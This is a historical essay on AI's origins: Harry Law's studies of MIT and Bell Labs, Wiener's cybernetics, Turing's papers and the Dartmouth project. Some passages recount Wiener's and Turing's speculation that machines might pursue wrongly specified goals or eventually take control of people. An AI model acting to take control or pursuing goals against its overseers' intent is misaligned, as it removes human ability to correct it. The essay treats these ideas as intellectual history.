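# Harry Law on the Origins of AI: Cybernetics, Turing and Dartmouth

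## Harry Law's work as a historian of AI

Harry Law is a historian of science who studies artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the stories researchers have told about their machines. Research on intelligent machines took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", and the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote several papers on whether a machine could think. In the summer of 1956, a small group of scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to discuss what was newly called "artificial intelligence". Law's academic papers cover later work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s and at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s. They are indirectly relevant to the origins of AI because they show how to interpret the claims scientists make for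 a young field.

In most short histories, AI begins in two steps. In 1950 Turing published a paper that proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by written answers alone. In 1956 the Dartmouth summer project turned the subject into a field. John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth, organised it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, and their 1955 funding proposal introduced the name. Dartmouth College still describes the project as "the birth of this field of research", and a plaque installed there in 2006 commemorates the founding of a discipline. Conference speakers repeat the sequence. GOTO Copenhagen's *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for software developers, starts with the Turing test and goes on to Dartmouth. Judging whether this standard account is also a founding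 myth, meaning an origin story that simplifies or distorts the record as a field repeats it, requires checking it against the documents of the time.

Law came to this history as a doctoral student in Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science, supervised by Richard Staley. The University of Cambridge gives the thesis topic as Bell Labs and the history of "complex information processing" and AI in the United States in the late twentieth century. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs of this kind, preferred the name "complex information processing" for work that others called AI. *Animo nullius*, an article on AI's origin story, cites a 2020 Cambridge dissertation by Jonnie Penn on complex information processing and AI in the middle of the century. Law thanks Penn in the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*.

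During his doctorate, Law worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and held a fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He has also written on policy, including a comment article in *Nature*, with L. Ho, on the global governance of AI. He has evidently left DeepMind. His Cambridge profile and the Sidestack directory entry for his newsletter, *Learning From Examples*, still place him there, but the newsletter's fuller description of itself, on Newsletterly, lists him as a "former Google DeepMind researcher".

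The newsletter is billed as a history of knowing, with essays on subjects including the cultural heritage of AI art and how fiction shapes public policy. Newsletterly lists it as inactive, with the last post five months old. A search found no accessible newsletter essay by Law on cybernetics, Turing or Dartmouth, so any account of how he argues has to rely on his academic papers.

### Visions of the future at MIT

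In *Computer vision* (2023), Law asks why computer scientists at MIT in the 1960s put such effort into telling the public what computers would one day do. He builds on the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define as a collectively imagined form of social life that a nation's scientific projects reflect. Jasanoff holds that states create such imaginaries to justify their position as champions of science. Law argues that state-funded scientists could create them too, and used them to win back some control over their research.

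Law's argument starts with how research at MIT was funded. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government pushed university research towards defence, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in 1958, helped choose which areas to favour. Sponsored research supplied about 80 per cent of MIT's operating budget in the 1960s, and in 1969 federal agencies provided 96 per cent of the sponsored money. In 1963 a $2 million ARPA grant launched Project MAC, the university's main computing programme. Law thinks this funding eventually gave the researchers more freedom, because so much expertise had collected in one place that the agencies lost their monopoly on saying what the future of computing should be. The researchers still had to reach an audience, and Law examines how they did so through film, television and the press.

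The most developed case is HAL 9000, the talking computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Minsky, by then the best-known AI researcher at MIT, advised the production. Law treats HAL as a "diegetic prototype", a term from the study of science in film for a technology that does not yet exist but works within the story, leading the audience to see it as feasible and worth building. HAL talks, sees, reads lips and makes plans. Minsky believed that the problem of creating such a machine would be largely solved "within a generation". He favoured the symbolic approach, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols according to rules, over the rival connectionist approach, which relied on networks of simple units that learn from data. Law reads the film as promoting Minsky's kind of AI to people who would never read a technical paper.

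HAL also kills members of its crew, which makes it an odd choice for promoting AI. Law responds by citing a 1968 *Playboy* interview in which Kubrick denied any hostility towards machines, and he reads the film as a warning about managing relations between people and computers badly. That reading seems fair, but the link to symbolic AI in particular is less convincing. Law bases it partly on Minsky's remark that HAL was "supposed to have the best of both worlds", which describes a combination of two things and does not obviously favour one of them.

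Television gave the researchers more control. In "The Thinking Machine", a 1961 programme that MIT made with the broadcaster CBS, Jerome Wiesner, director of the university's Research Laboratory of Electronics, predicted a revolution that would "change the face of the earth". From 1963 MIT had its own series, on which the computer scientist Fernando Corbató explained time-sharing. Computers of the period processed requests in batches. Corbató's system connected many consoles to one central machine and gave each a portion of its time, and he told viewers that computing would not reach most people without something like it. Law points out that, on this forecast, the public could have this future only if it adopted a technology that MIT was developing. Three years later Corbató and Robert Fano described the same system in *Scientific American* as "an intellectual public utility".

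Law examines who appears in these futures. "The Thinking Machine" had a white presenter and a white expert, and it borrowed the scene from the 1927 film *Metropolis* in which a robot turns into a white woman. Black researchers were working at Project MAC and at Wiesner's laboratory in the same decade, but the visions MIT sent out did not include them.

Scientists also used these visions in disputes with each other. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of the single-layer neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1958. Law discusses the book alongside a 1968 *New York Times* article in which Minsky outlined a machine to help construction engineers. The machine would have to "know" the properties of the objects it handled, an ability people associated with symbolic systems. So newspaper readers saw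 the symbolic approach presented as a helpful machine on a building site a year before specialists received the case against neural networks, its competitor.

All this is good evidence of what MIT's researchers said in public, but weaker evidence for the other half of the thesis, that they were covertly steering the research environment. Law cites no ARPA decision that changed because of a film or a broadcast, and no letter in which a researcher states that aim. The better-supported half is still useful to anyone reading the early history of AI. Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth project, was competing for position within the field while he described it to outsiders, and readers need to keep that in mind when they use his descriptions.

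### The word "neural" at Bell Labs

Names, like films, can shape how people see a technology. Law challenged the label "generative AI" in *There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'* (2023), an essay for the trade publication AI Business, which opens by describing how quickly the label had spread to programs for writing, images, speech, code and music. His Bell Labs paper examines the name "neural network". An artificial neural network is a form of statistical learning in which a training procedure adjusts the numerical "weights" of a set of connected units until the network gives the right outputs for its examples. Law asks how networks that read handwritten digits came to be seen as something like a brain, and what the comparison hid. The paper belongs to a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*. The issue's introduction, *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), warns that a history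 centred on particular technical systems can obscure the wider developments that AI is part of, and Law's paper fits that view closely.

Law reads Bell Labs' technical papers alongside AT&T's promotional films, press interviews and an oral history, and he begins with the company's finances. In 1982 AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Labs, agreed with the federal government to give up its regional operating companies in return for the right to sell computers. The *Washington Post* estimated that AT&T's assets would drop from about $152 billion in 1983 to $34 billion in 1984. Robert Lucky, a Bell Labs executive, later said that the break-up had ended "blue sky thinking" and pushed the laboratory towards products. Under this pressure, Richard Howard and Larry Jackel founded the Adaptive Systems Research Department in Holmdel, New Jersey, in 1984 to build networks in silicon.

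The Bell Labs group used the language of the brain from the start. A 1987 conference paper by John Denker and colleagues described the brain as an "organic computer", and in the same year the *Financial Times* reported on a Bell Labs chip that "mimics the way some brain cells retrieve information". When Yann LeCun, Denker and Sara Solla found that a network could perform better after they deleted many of its weights, they named the technique "optimal brain damage". By 1991 a journalist at *R & D Magazine* was writing that neural networks "think like you and me". The researchers were sometimes more careful than their admirers. In 1989 Denker complained about people who promoted neural networks as a general problem solver. Law reports this complaint although it complicates his case, because Denker used the brain metaphor but rejected the largest conclusion that others drew from it.

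The central episode concerns ZIP codes, the numerical postcodes on American mail. In 1988 Denker, Howard, Jackel and six colleagues published results from a network that classified handwritten digits. It used more than 10,000 images that the US Postal Service had collected, sorted and photographed. The network misread 6 per cent of the digits, while the group estimated that a human reader would misread 2.5 per cent. The researchers nevertheless compared some of the network's filters with the feature detectors of biological vision, citing a 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex.

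LeCun then led a second attempt using backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the weights in each layer. The error rate fell to 5 per cent. (Law dates this paper to 1988 in one passage and 1989 in another; the journal issue is from 1989.) But people had done much of the work before the network processed any digits. Postal Service contractors, including Ching-Huei Wang and Sargur Srihari of the State University of New York, had devised a way to find the ZIP code on an envelope and cut it into separate numerals. The researchers removed stray marks and scaled every image to one size. They described all this as "minimal preprocessing". A 1990 version, which used 9,298 numerals from mail passing through the Buffalo post office, lowered the error rate to 3.4 per cent. Each drop looked like an improvement in the network's ability to recognise digits, and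 the error rate did not reflect the contractors' contribution.

To explain how such a narrow test could support such a broad claim, Law borrows the idea of the "proxy" from the historian Dylan Mulvin, whose book on the subject he reviewed in 2023. A proxy is something that people agree to let stand in for a larger part of the world so that research can proceed. Digits from envelopes stood in for handwritten numbers in general, the network's filters for those of the visual system, and the network itself for a brain. Each substitution is convenient and none is absurd, but a reader who accepts them all has moved from a score on postal digits to a claim about perception. Reaching a human brain then seems to require only bigger and faster chips. A newspaper profile of Bell Labs in 1993 predicted just that, with the "intelligence" of microchips rising ten-thousandfold until they approached the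 brain's complexity.

The networks also relied on human labour when used outside the laboratory. Most early applications were within AT&T, such as searching the company's technical documents. In 1993 the group worked with the Postal Service on locating addresses and reported 98 per cent accuracy on clean images and 75 per cent on noisy ones. Craig Nohl of Bell Labs told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that in practice the system read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and sent the rest "to a human for sorting". A company spokesman had promised that such research would relieve people of drudgery. Law concludes that talk of brains hid both the labour of clerks and contractors and the institutional resources on which the networks depended.

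"Invisible" is too strong for some of this evidence. Nohl described the human sorters to a newspaper, and the researchers credited the contractors in print. Law also says that LeCun and his colleagues "later acknowledged" that cutting up ZIP codes was a "very difficult problem", but his footnotes cite the same page of a 1989 article for both that admission and the phrase "minimal preprocessing". Unless a footnote is wrong, they disclosed the difficulty at the same time as they supposedly played it down. The evidence still supports a more modest version of the argument, which is that anyone who read the technical papers could learn about the labour, but the name "neural network", with its built-in comparison to the brain, reached many more people than the papers did.

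The Bell Labs paper also remarks on popular histories of AI, in which connectionism loses out to symbolic AI in a "winter" in the 1960s and comes back in a "summer" in the 1980s. Law observes that these "folk histories" usually credit the return to technical advances like backpropagation, and that other scholars contest this and point to material, political and social circumstances. His own account, with its antitrust settlement and postal contractors, also emphasizes such circumstances. But in *Computer vision*, published the same year, he repeats without objection the common view that *Perceptrons* turned researchers away from neural networks, which is part of the same folk history. Both papers concern events after the Dartmouth meeting, by some thirty years in the case of Bell Labs, and Law does not assess Turing's role or the events of 1956 in either.

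## Cybernetics and machine intelligence before 1956

*An introduction to the history of AI*, which introduces the journal issue containing Law's Bell Labs paper, describes Turing's 1950 paper and the Dartmouth meeting as "conventional origin myths". In the 1940s, Wiener, Turing and their colleagues were already writing about machines that learn and pursue goals.

### Wiener and the anti-aircraft gun

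By the start of the Second World War, aircraft had become too fast for the old methods of aiming at them. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that a plane now moved at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shell, so the gun had to fire at where the plane was going to be.

If a shell takes 10 seconds to reach a plane flying straight at a steady 100 metres a second, the gunner must aim 1,000 metres ahead of the plane. If the pilot slows to 94 metres a second just as the gun fires, the plane covers only 940 metres and the shell bursts 60 metres in front of it. A gunner who measures that miss and subtracts it from the next lead will aim 940 metres ahead, and will hit the plane if it keeps to its new speed. This use of a measured result to correct the next action is called feedback.

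The size of the correction matters as much as its direction. A gunner who corrects by two and a half times the miss will aim 850 metres ahead, and the shot will fall 90 metres short. The next correction moves the aim to 1,075 metres, which is 135 metres too far. Each correction is in the right direction, but the misses grow. Engineers call this "hunting", and Wiener's example was a ship's steering engine that swings the rudder too far one way and then further the other.

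Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted a machine that would predict curved flight from tracking data. A plane's past path gives some statistical guide to its future one, because a pilot under fire has limited freedom. Too sharp a turn will make the pilot black out or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a frightened pilot tends to follow habits learned in training. But the better Wiener and Bigelow's first designs followed a smooth path, the more violently they oscillated when the path was slightly rough.

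Wiener and Bigelow dealt with this by defining the best prediction statistically. If x(t + 10) is the plane's position ten seconds from now and p(t) is the prediction made now, the best rule minimises the average of (x(t + 10) − p(t))² over the kinds of flight the gunner expects. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one miss of 100 metres counts as much as four of 50. Given the statistics of the flights, they could derive the best rule mathematically and build apparatus that approximated it.

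This work was of little use to gunners. Wiener conceded that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curves, although the mathematics proved useful for other purposes, such as separating signals from noise. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Andrew Pickering says that the project "was not a success" and that it was important for what it led Wiener to think about purpose.

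That line of thought began with the gunner who usually pointed the gun and the pilot who flew the target, because the mathematics had to describe their behaviour too. Wiener and Bigelow suspected that people also control their movements by feedback. A person decides to pick up a pencil without deciding which muscles to contract, and the nervous system keeps reducing the distance between hand and pencil. If they were right, some people with damaged nervous systems ought to overshoot and oscillate like a faulty rudder. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any such condition existed, and he replied at once that it did. Physicians called it purpose tremor and often found it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. This was a good result for a theory that came out of gunnery, but it was only one match, with a disorder that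 physicians already knew about.

### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned the analogy into a general theory. They proposed studying any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs rather than its material. They defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, though they admitted that this was vague. A target-seeking torpedo meets the definition, but a clock does not because its hands move towards no final condition.

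They then narrowed the old word "teleological", meaning directed to an end, to cover only behaviour controlled by the remaining error while the action is under way. A target-seeking torpedo behaves this way, as does a person carrying a glass of water to the mouth. In a patient with cerebellar disease who spills the water, the same mechanism is failing. A snake striking at a frog does not meet the definition, because the strike is over before the snake could see that it was missing and correct its aim. Some feedback systems also predict. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, and a gunner must likewise aim ahead of a plane, whereas an amoeba follows its source without anticipating any movement.

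The theory appealed to philosophers because it explained purpose without requiring a cause in the future. The torpedo turns because of a signal it receives now, and its "goal" is the state in which the error would be zero. But the theory explains only how a system pursues a goal, not how it came to have that goal. It also claimed less about machines than later enthusiasm might suggest. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected a robot built with the technology of 1943 to be faster and stronger than an animal, but with "quite rudimentary" learning and memory.

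The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called the article "the first great paper on cybernetics", as quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. The subject had no name when the article appeared. Wiener and his colleagues chose "cybernetics", from the Greek for "steersman", in 1947. By then, more researchers had become involved. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts had published a paper in 1943 that treated nerve cells as logical switches. Wiener saw that a cell which either fires or does not is like a binary digit, and he showed Pitts that vacuum tubes could do the same job. Over the winter of 1943–44, he and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton to discuss their work.

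The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, which had hosted Rosenblueth's first presentation of these ideas in 1942, supported a series of conferences on them from 1946 to 1953. The guests came from psychology, linguistics and anthropology as well as the natural sciences, and the History of Anthropology Review describes their hope for a common language that would apply information and feedback to everything from the cell to society. More important for the history of AI, they debated how brains relate to computers and whether machines could learn from their environments, which Communications of the ACM describes as central topics. In 1951 Claude Shannon, later one of the Dartmouth organisers, showed the group a machine that explored a maze by trial and error and remembered the way through.

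### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In a 1949 article that he drafted for the *New York Times* but the paper never ran, Wiener asked what happens when someone gives a goal-seeking machine the wrong goal. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction that machines would do what people asked of them, "not what we ought to ask them to do". Wiener illustrated the problem with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a magic charm grants a father's wish through his son's death. He feared automatic factories that could ruin their owners by following orders too literally, and military machines that would win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

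In a lecture at the end of 1959, which *Science* published the next year, he also argued that people want their slaves to be both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". As machines improved, they might therefore come to dominate people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had imagined in the 1860s.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had attended the Dartmouth meeting, published a refutation in the same journal. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seemed to have, he argued, were the programmer's own or followed from them by rules the programmer had supplied.

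Samuel had unusual authority on this point because he had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). In Wiener's description, the program scored each possible move as a weighted sum of factors, such as the number of pieces on each side and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest score. At intervals it recalculated the weights from the record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel.

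Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's first warning. A machine can carry out a badly chosen instruction without having a will, and if it produces only what people put into it, it will reproduce their mistakes about the goal. Samuel's allowance for derived intentions weakens his reply further, because Wiener feared that a machine would take sensible steps towards the wrong goal. People also can't always predict what a machine will do from what they put into it. Samuel wrote every rule by which his checkers program learned, but he could not foresee its play well enough to win.

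Samuel's objection to the claim about domination is stronger. A clever slave is hard to control partly because the slave wants to be free, and Wiener's comparison gives no reason to think a checkers program wants anything. Wiener made a better argument in the same lecture, that a machine may act so quickly that people discover a mistake only after the damage is done. This can happen even if the machine has no will.

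### Turing's papers, 1947 to 1951

Turing had dealt with a very similar objection ten years before Samuel, in the paper that the standard account treats as a beginning. By then he had been working on machine intelligence for at least three years. On 20 February 1947 he lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Most of the lecture concerned hardware and programming, but towards the end he said that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". A computer that stores its instructions in the same memory as its data can alter those instructions, and Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learned much from a teacher and added more by independent work.

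Turing had proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question, which might seem to show that machines must always fall short of mathematicians. He answered this objection by pointing out that mathematicians make mistakes, and argued that a machine that must never be wrong cannot be intelligent. He asked for "fair play" in judging machines.

The 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which Turing wrote for the same laboratory, describes how such learning might work. Its most original idea is the "unorganised machine", a network of simple units wired together at random. Each unit receives two signals, each 0 or 1, from other units. At every tick of a shared clock, it outputs 0 if both signals were 1, and 1 otherwise. The network does nothing useful at first. Turing then added switches that let a trainer make or break connections from outside and gradually organise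 the network. He thought a newborn child's cortex was an unorganised machine that education organises.

Turing tried a related scheme on paper. The machine began with gaps in its instructions and filled them at random. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancelled the latest guesses, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He managed to train the machine into a general-purpose computer, but he admitted that the method was disappointing because it was too unlike how people teach children.

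These networks preceded Rosenblatt's by ten years but did not have comparable influence, because the report stayed unpublished until 1968, when it appeared in a collection of papers on cybernetics. The 1950 date is therefore partly justified. Turing began thinking about machine intelligence earlier, but 1950 is when a wide readership could first learn his views.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" He said that settling it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and send typed answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He had tried a similar test with chess in 1948, asking a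 weak player to guess whether the opponent was another weak player or a person following a written program.

Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would have to deceive interrogators at least three times in ten. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, that interrogators in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

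Scholars disagree about how literally Turing meant the game. Gonçalves's doctoral thesis, *As máquinas vão pensar* (2020), concludes that it can only have been a thought experiment. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to Turing's paper, thought the whole article was "propaganda" to make people take machine intelligence seriously. Gandy's description suits the paper's joking tone. Gonçalves's conclusion goes too far, because Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

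One objection Turing considered came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Samuel made a similar claim, that nothing comes out that has not been put in. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was happening inside it. Samuel's checkers program later supported Turing's reply.

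In 1950, Turing suggested building a "child machine". Rather than write a program to imitate an adult mind, researchers would write a simpler one to imitate a child's and then educate it. If one design learned badly, they could try another. Teaching would involve rewards and punishments, but he thought these conveyed too little information alone, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some symbolic language. He joked that the machine could not attend school without the other children "making excessive fun of it". Diane Proudfoot (2017) argues that there was a serious research programme behind the jokes and that AI researchers largely ignored it for many years. The standard account also omits this proposal, although it includes the test that Turing hoped such a machine could pass.

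In his 1951 talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wiener cited Butler on the same subject eight years later. But his concern did not depend, as Turing's did, on machines becoming more intelligent than people, since his automatic factory could ruin its owner without being intelligent.

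### Turing among the cyberneticians

In his book, Wiener ranked Turing "perhaps first" among those who had studied the logical possibilities of the machine, and the two men talked about cybernetics when Wiener visited England in 1947. Turing also belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining and discussion group that the neurologist John Bates founded in London in 1949. Bates meant it for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". Its members included the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the physiologist W. Grey Walter, who built small wheeled robots that steered towards light. In December 1950 Turing spoke to the club on educating a digital computer.

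Turing and the cyberneticians all treated the brain as a kind of machine, expected machines to learn, and judged them by their behaviour rather than their materials. Around 1946 Turing wrote to Ashby that modelling the brain interested him more than the practical uses of his computer. But he and the cyberneticians differed over how to model the brain. Ashby was planning a special device to demonstrate how a nervous system adapts, and in the same letter Turing advised him to simulate it on the Automatic Computing Engine instead. Ashby built his device anyway, the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units that responded to a disturbance by trying new settings until it was stable again.

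Ashby and Walter saw the brain mainly as an organ for coping with a changing environment, and they thought building a physical machine that kept its balance or found the light was a direct way to study it. Turing wanted to know how much of human thinking a general-purpose computer could reproduce. In 1948 he considered building a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels, but decided this would be slow and impractical. He preferred to begin with tasks that needed almost no body, such as playing chess, translating languages, breaking codes and doing mathematics. By 1950 he was less sure, and suggested that researchers both work on abstract tasks like chess and try teaching a machine with good sense organs to speak English.

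Pickering similarly distinguishes cybernetics, which pictured the brain as engaged with the world through feedback, from the symbolic AI that came out of computer science in the 1950s. Turing's work has features of both. His choice of tasks and his reliance on the programmed computer resemble those of the later field, for which McCarthy wanted a name that would distinguish it from cybernetics. His random networks and his child machine, which were to acquire their abilities through training, are closer to the ideas discussed at the Ratio Club and the Macy conferences.

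## The Dartmouth summer project and what it founded

Founding a field can mean naming it, gathering its people, setting its programme or doing its first work. The Dartmouth organisers have a strong claim to having named AI, but only a weak claim to having done its first work, and historians disagree about the other two. Law does not examine the meeting. The main critics of the founding story are the historian Stephanie Dick and the editors of the journal issue that contains Law's Bell Labs paper. Dick is one of those editors, so their criticisms are not independent.

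### The proposal

In June 1955 McCarthy and Shannon took their idea to Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research. According to the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, Morison was unsure whether money would be available for such a visionary project. McCarthy, Shannon, Minsky and Rochester formally proposed the project in early September.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for a "2 month, 10 man study" based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues thought a "carefully selected group of scientists" could make a significant advance on at least one problem in a summer.

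The words "in principle" mean that a failed attempt would not refute the conjecture. A team that spent ten years trying and failing to describe how people understand jokes could still believe that a description existed. Success with one ability, such as chess, would not confirm a claim about every ability either. The organisers stated the conjecture as a working assumption and had no plan to test it.

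They listed seven topics. The first was programming, because they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, even if the computers of 1955 were also too slow and small. The second was language. If thinking largely consists of manipulating words by rules, a machine could form a generalisation by adding a new word and rules linking sentences that contain it to other sentences. They conceded that nobody had made this idea precise or worked out an example. They also wanted to study networks of artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves, and ways of forming abstractions from sensory data. They suspected that creativity might be competent thinking with some added randomness, guided by intuition.

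The remaining topic was the size of a calculation. A machine can solve some problems by trying every possible answer, but the number of answers grows quickly with the number of choices. A problem with 50 yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰ answers, or about 10¹⁵. A machine that checks a million a second would need about 36 years to try them all, and each extra choice would double the time. The organisers wanted a way to measure how efficient a method was, which required a theory of how complex different calculations are.

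The Dartmouth proposal called a problem well defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. The project itself did not meet that standard, because the proposal gave no test for whether a machine had formed a concept or improved itself. Turing had at least proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence.

The full typescript also contains separate research plans. Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain. Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells, and planned one that would form an internal model of its surroundings and test actions on that model before taking them. He hoped to have a design "fairly close to the stage of programming" by the summer. (This remark comes from Minsky's plan, though Hertog attributes it to McCarthy in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*.) Rochester, who had helped design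 IBM's 701 computer, asked how a machine could show originality. McCarthy wanted to create an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself.

The organisers asked for $13,500. The foundation gave them about $7,500, according to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*.

### The summer of 1956

The planned group of ten working together for two months never formed. Rauner Library's *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), a post from Dartmouth's archive, describes "a rolling series of talks and meetings" on the top floor of the mathematics department, with people coming and going over six to eight weeks. The Dartmouth (2023), the student newspaper, gives the length as six weeks, while KubeDojo dates the meeting from 18 June to 17 August, which is more than eight weeks. Hertog reports that some visitors stayed only for days or hours.

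McCarthy lost his list of attendees, as WE's *Dartmouth Summer Research Project 1956* (2026) recounts, so historians depend heavily on the papers of Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher interested in how machines could learn from examples. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the summer from his notes and those of his friends. About twenty people came at some point, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. The visitors included several leading figures in cybernetics, among them McCulloch, Ashby and Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on anti-aircraft prediction.

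McCarthy was disappointed. He later told the writer Pamela McCorduck that everyone there was "pretty stubborn about pursuing the ideas that he had before he came", and that he saw no real exchange of ideas. In 2006 he said the plan had failed because the foundation had provided only half the money and, more importantly, because the participants had their own research agendas.

The meeting produced no joint report or proceedings, but McCarthy underrated the exchange of ideas there. Minsky sketched a program for proving theorems in school geometry, and Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter built such a program. Solomonoff circulated a paper on a machine that would find patterns in examples and use them to make predictions. These results were a reasonable return on $7,500, but they fell short of the significant advance the organisers had expected the group to make.

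### Why "artificial intelligence"

In the early 1950s, researchers had several names for work on thinking machines. History of Data Science's *Dartmouth Summer Research Project* lists cybernetics, automata theory and complex information processing. McCarthy and Shannon were editing a volume called *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy was disappointed that few of the papers they received dealt with the possibility that computers could be intelligent. "Automata" covers any machine that follows rules, including very simple ones, so contributors had no reason to discuss intelligence. McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in the Dartmouth proposal to make the goal explicit.

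McCarthy later gave another reason. *What's in a name?* (Mishra, 2024) quotes a document from his archive at Stanford in which he wrote that he had wanted "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, which uses continuously varying signals. He also did not want "to accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him".

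This is a recollection from about thirty years later, when AI and cybernetics had separated. The organisers did not mention cybernetics in their 1955 proposal, and they cited McCulloch and Pitts among those who had made progress on neuron nets. McCarthy may well have felt this way about Wiener in 1955, but the proposal shows no break with the cyberneticians' work.

Many participants "balked at" the new name, according to *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*. In the same work, McCarthy said he would not swear he had never seen the phrase before, but he credited the conference with making it dominant. Newell and Simon still used a different term in September 1956, when they published a description of their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, under the title "The Logic Theory Machine: A Complex Information Processing System". Simon eventually accepted the new name, writing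 in a passage reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He also mistakenly thought someone had coined it at MIT, although he had attended the Dartmouth meeting.

Newell and Simon's name described what their programs did, without implying that a machine was intelligent. McCarthy's name was more ambitious but didn't tie the field to a method. A researcher could replace symbolic rules with neural networks and still be working on artificial intelligence, whereas work that abandoned feedback would have been hard to call cybernetics. That flexibility probably helped the name to last. In *Building the Second Mind*, Skinner (2012) writes that the field "was not declared until 1956". "Declared" is apt because people were already doing such work.

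### The Logic Theorist

McCorduck, in *Allen Newell*, calls the Logic Theorist "the first working AI program". It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. In that book, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", and one of the axioms is that "A or A" implies A. To prove that if p implies not-p, then not-p is true, the program substitutes not-p for A in this axiom, which gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. It then rewrites "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

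Harder theorems required several steps, and the program often worked backwards. To prove a statement B, it searched for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Trying every combination of axioms would have taken far too long, a problem McCarthy and colleagues had described when discussing the size of a calculation. So Newell and Simon gave the program rules of thumb, or "heuristics", for choosing which steps to try. These could miss a proof but greatly reduced the search. With Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, they reported that the program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

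Newell and Simon worked out the method in late 1955 and tested it by hand early in 1956, before the Dartmouth meeting. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI research began there. They did not need McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence", his funding or his guests. Dartmouth gave them, at most, an early audience.

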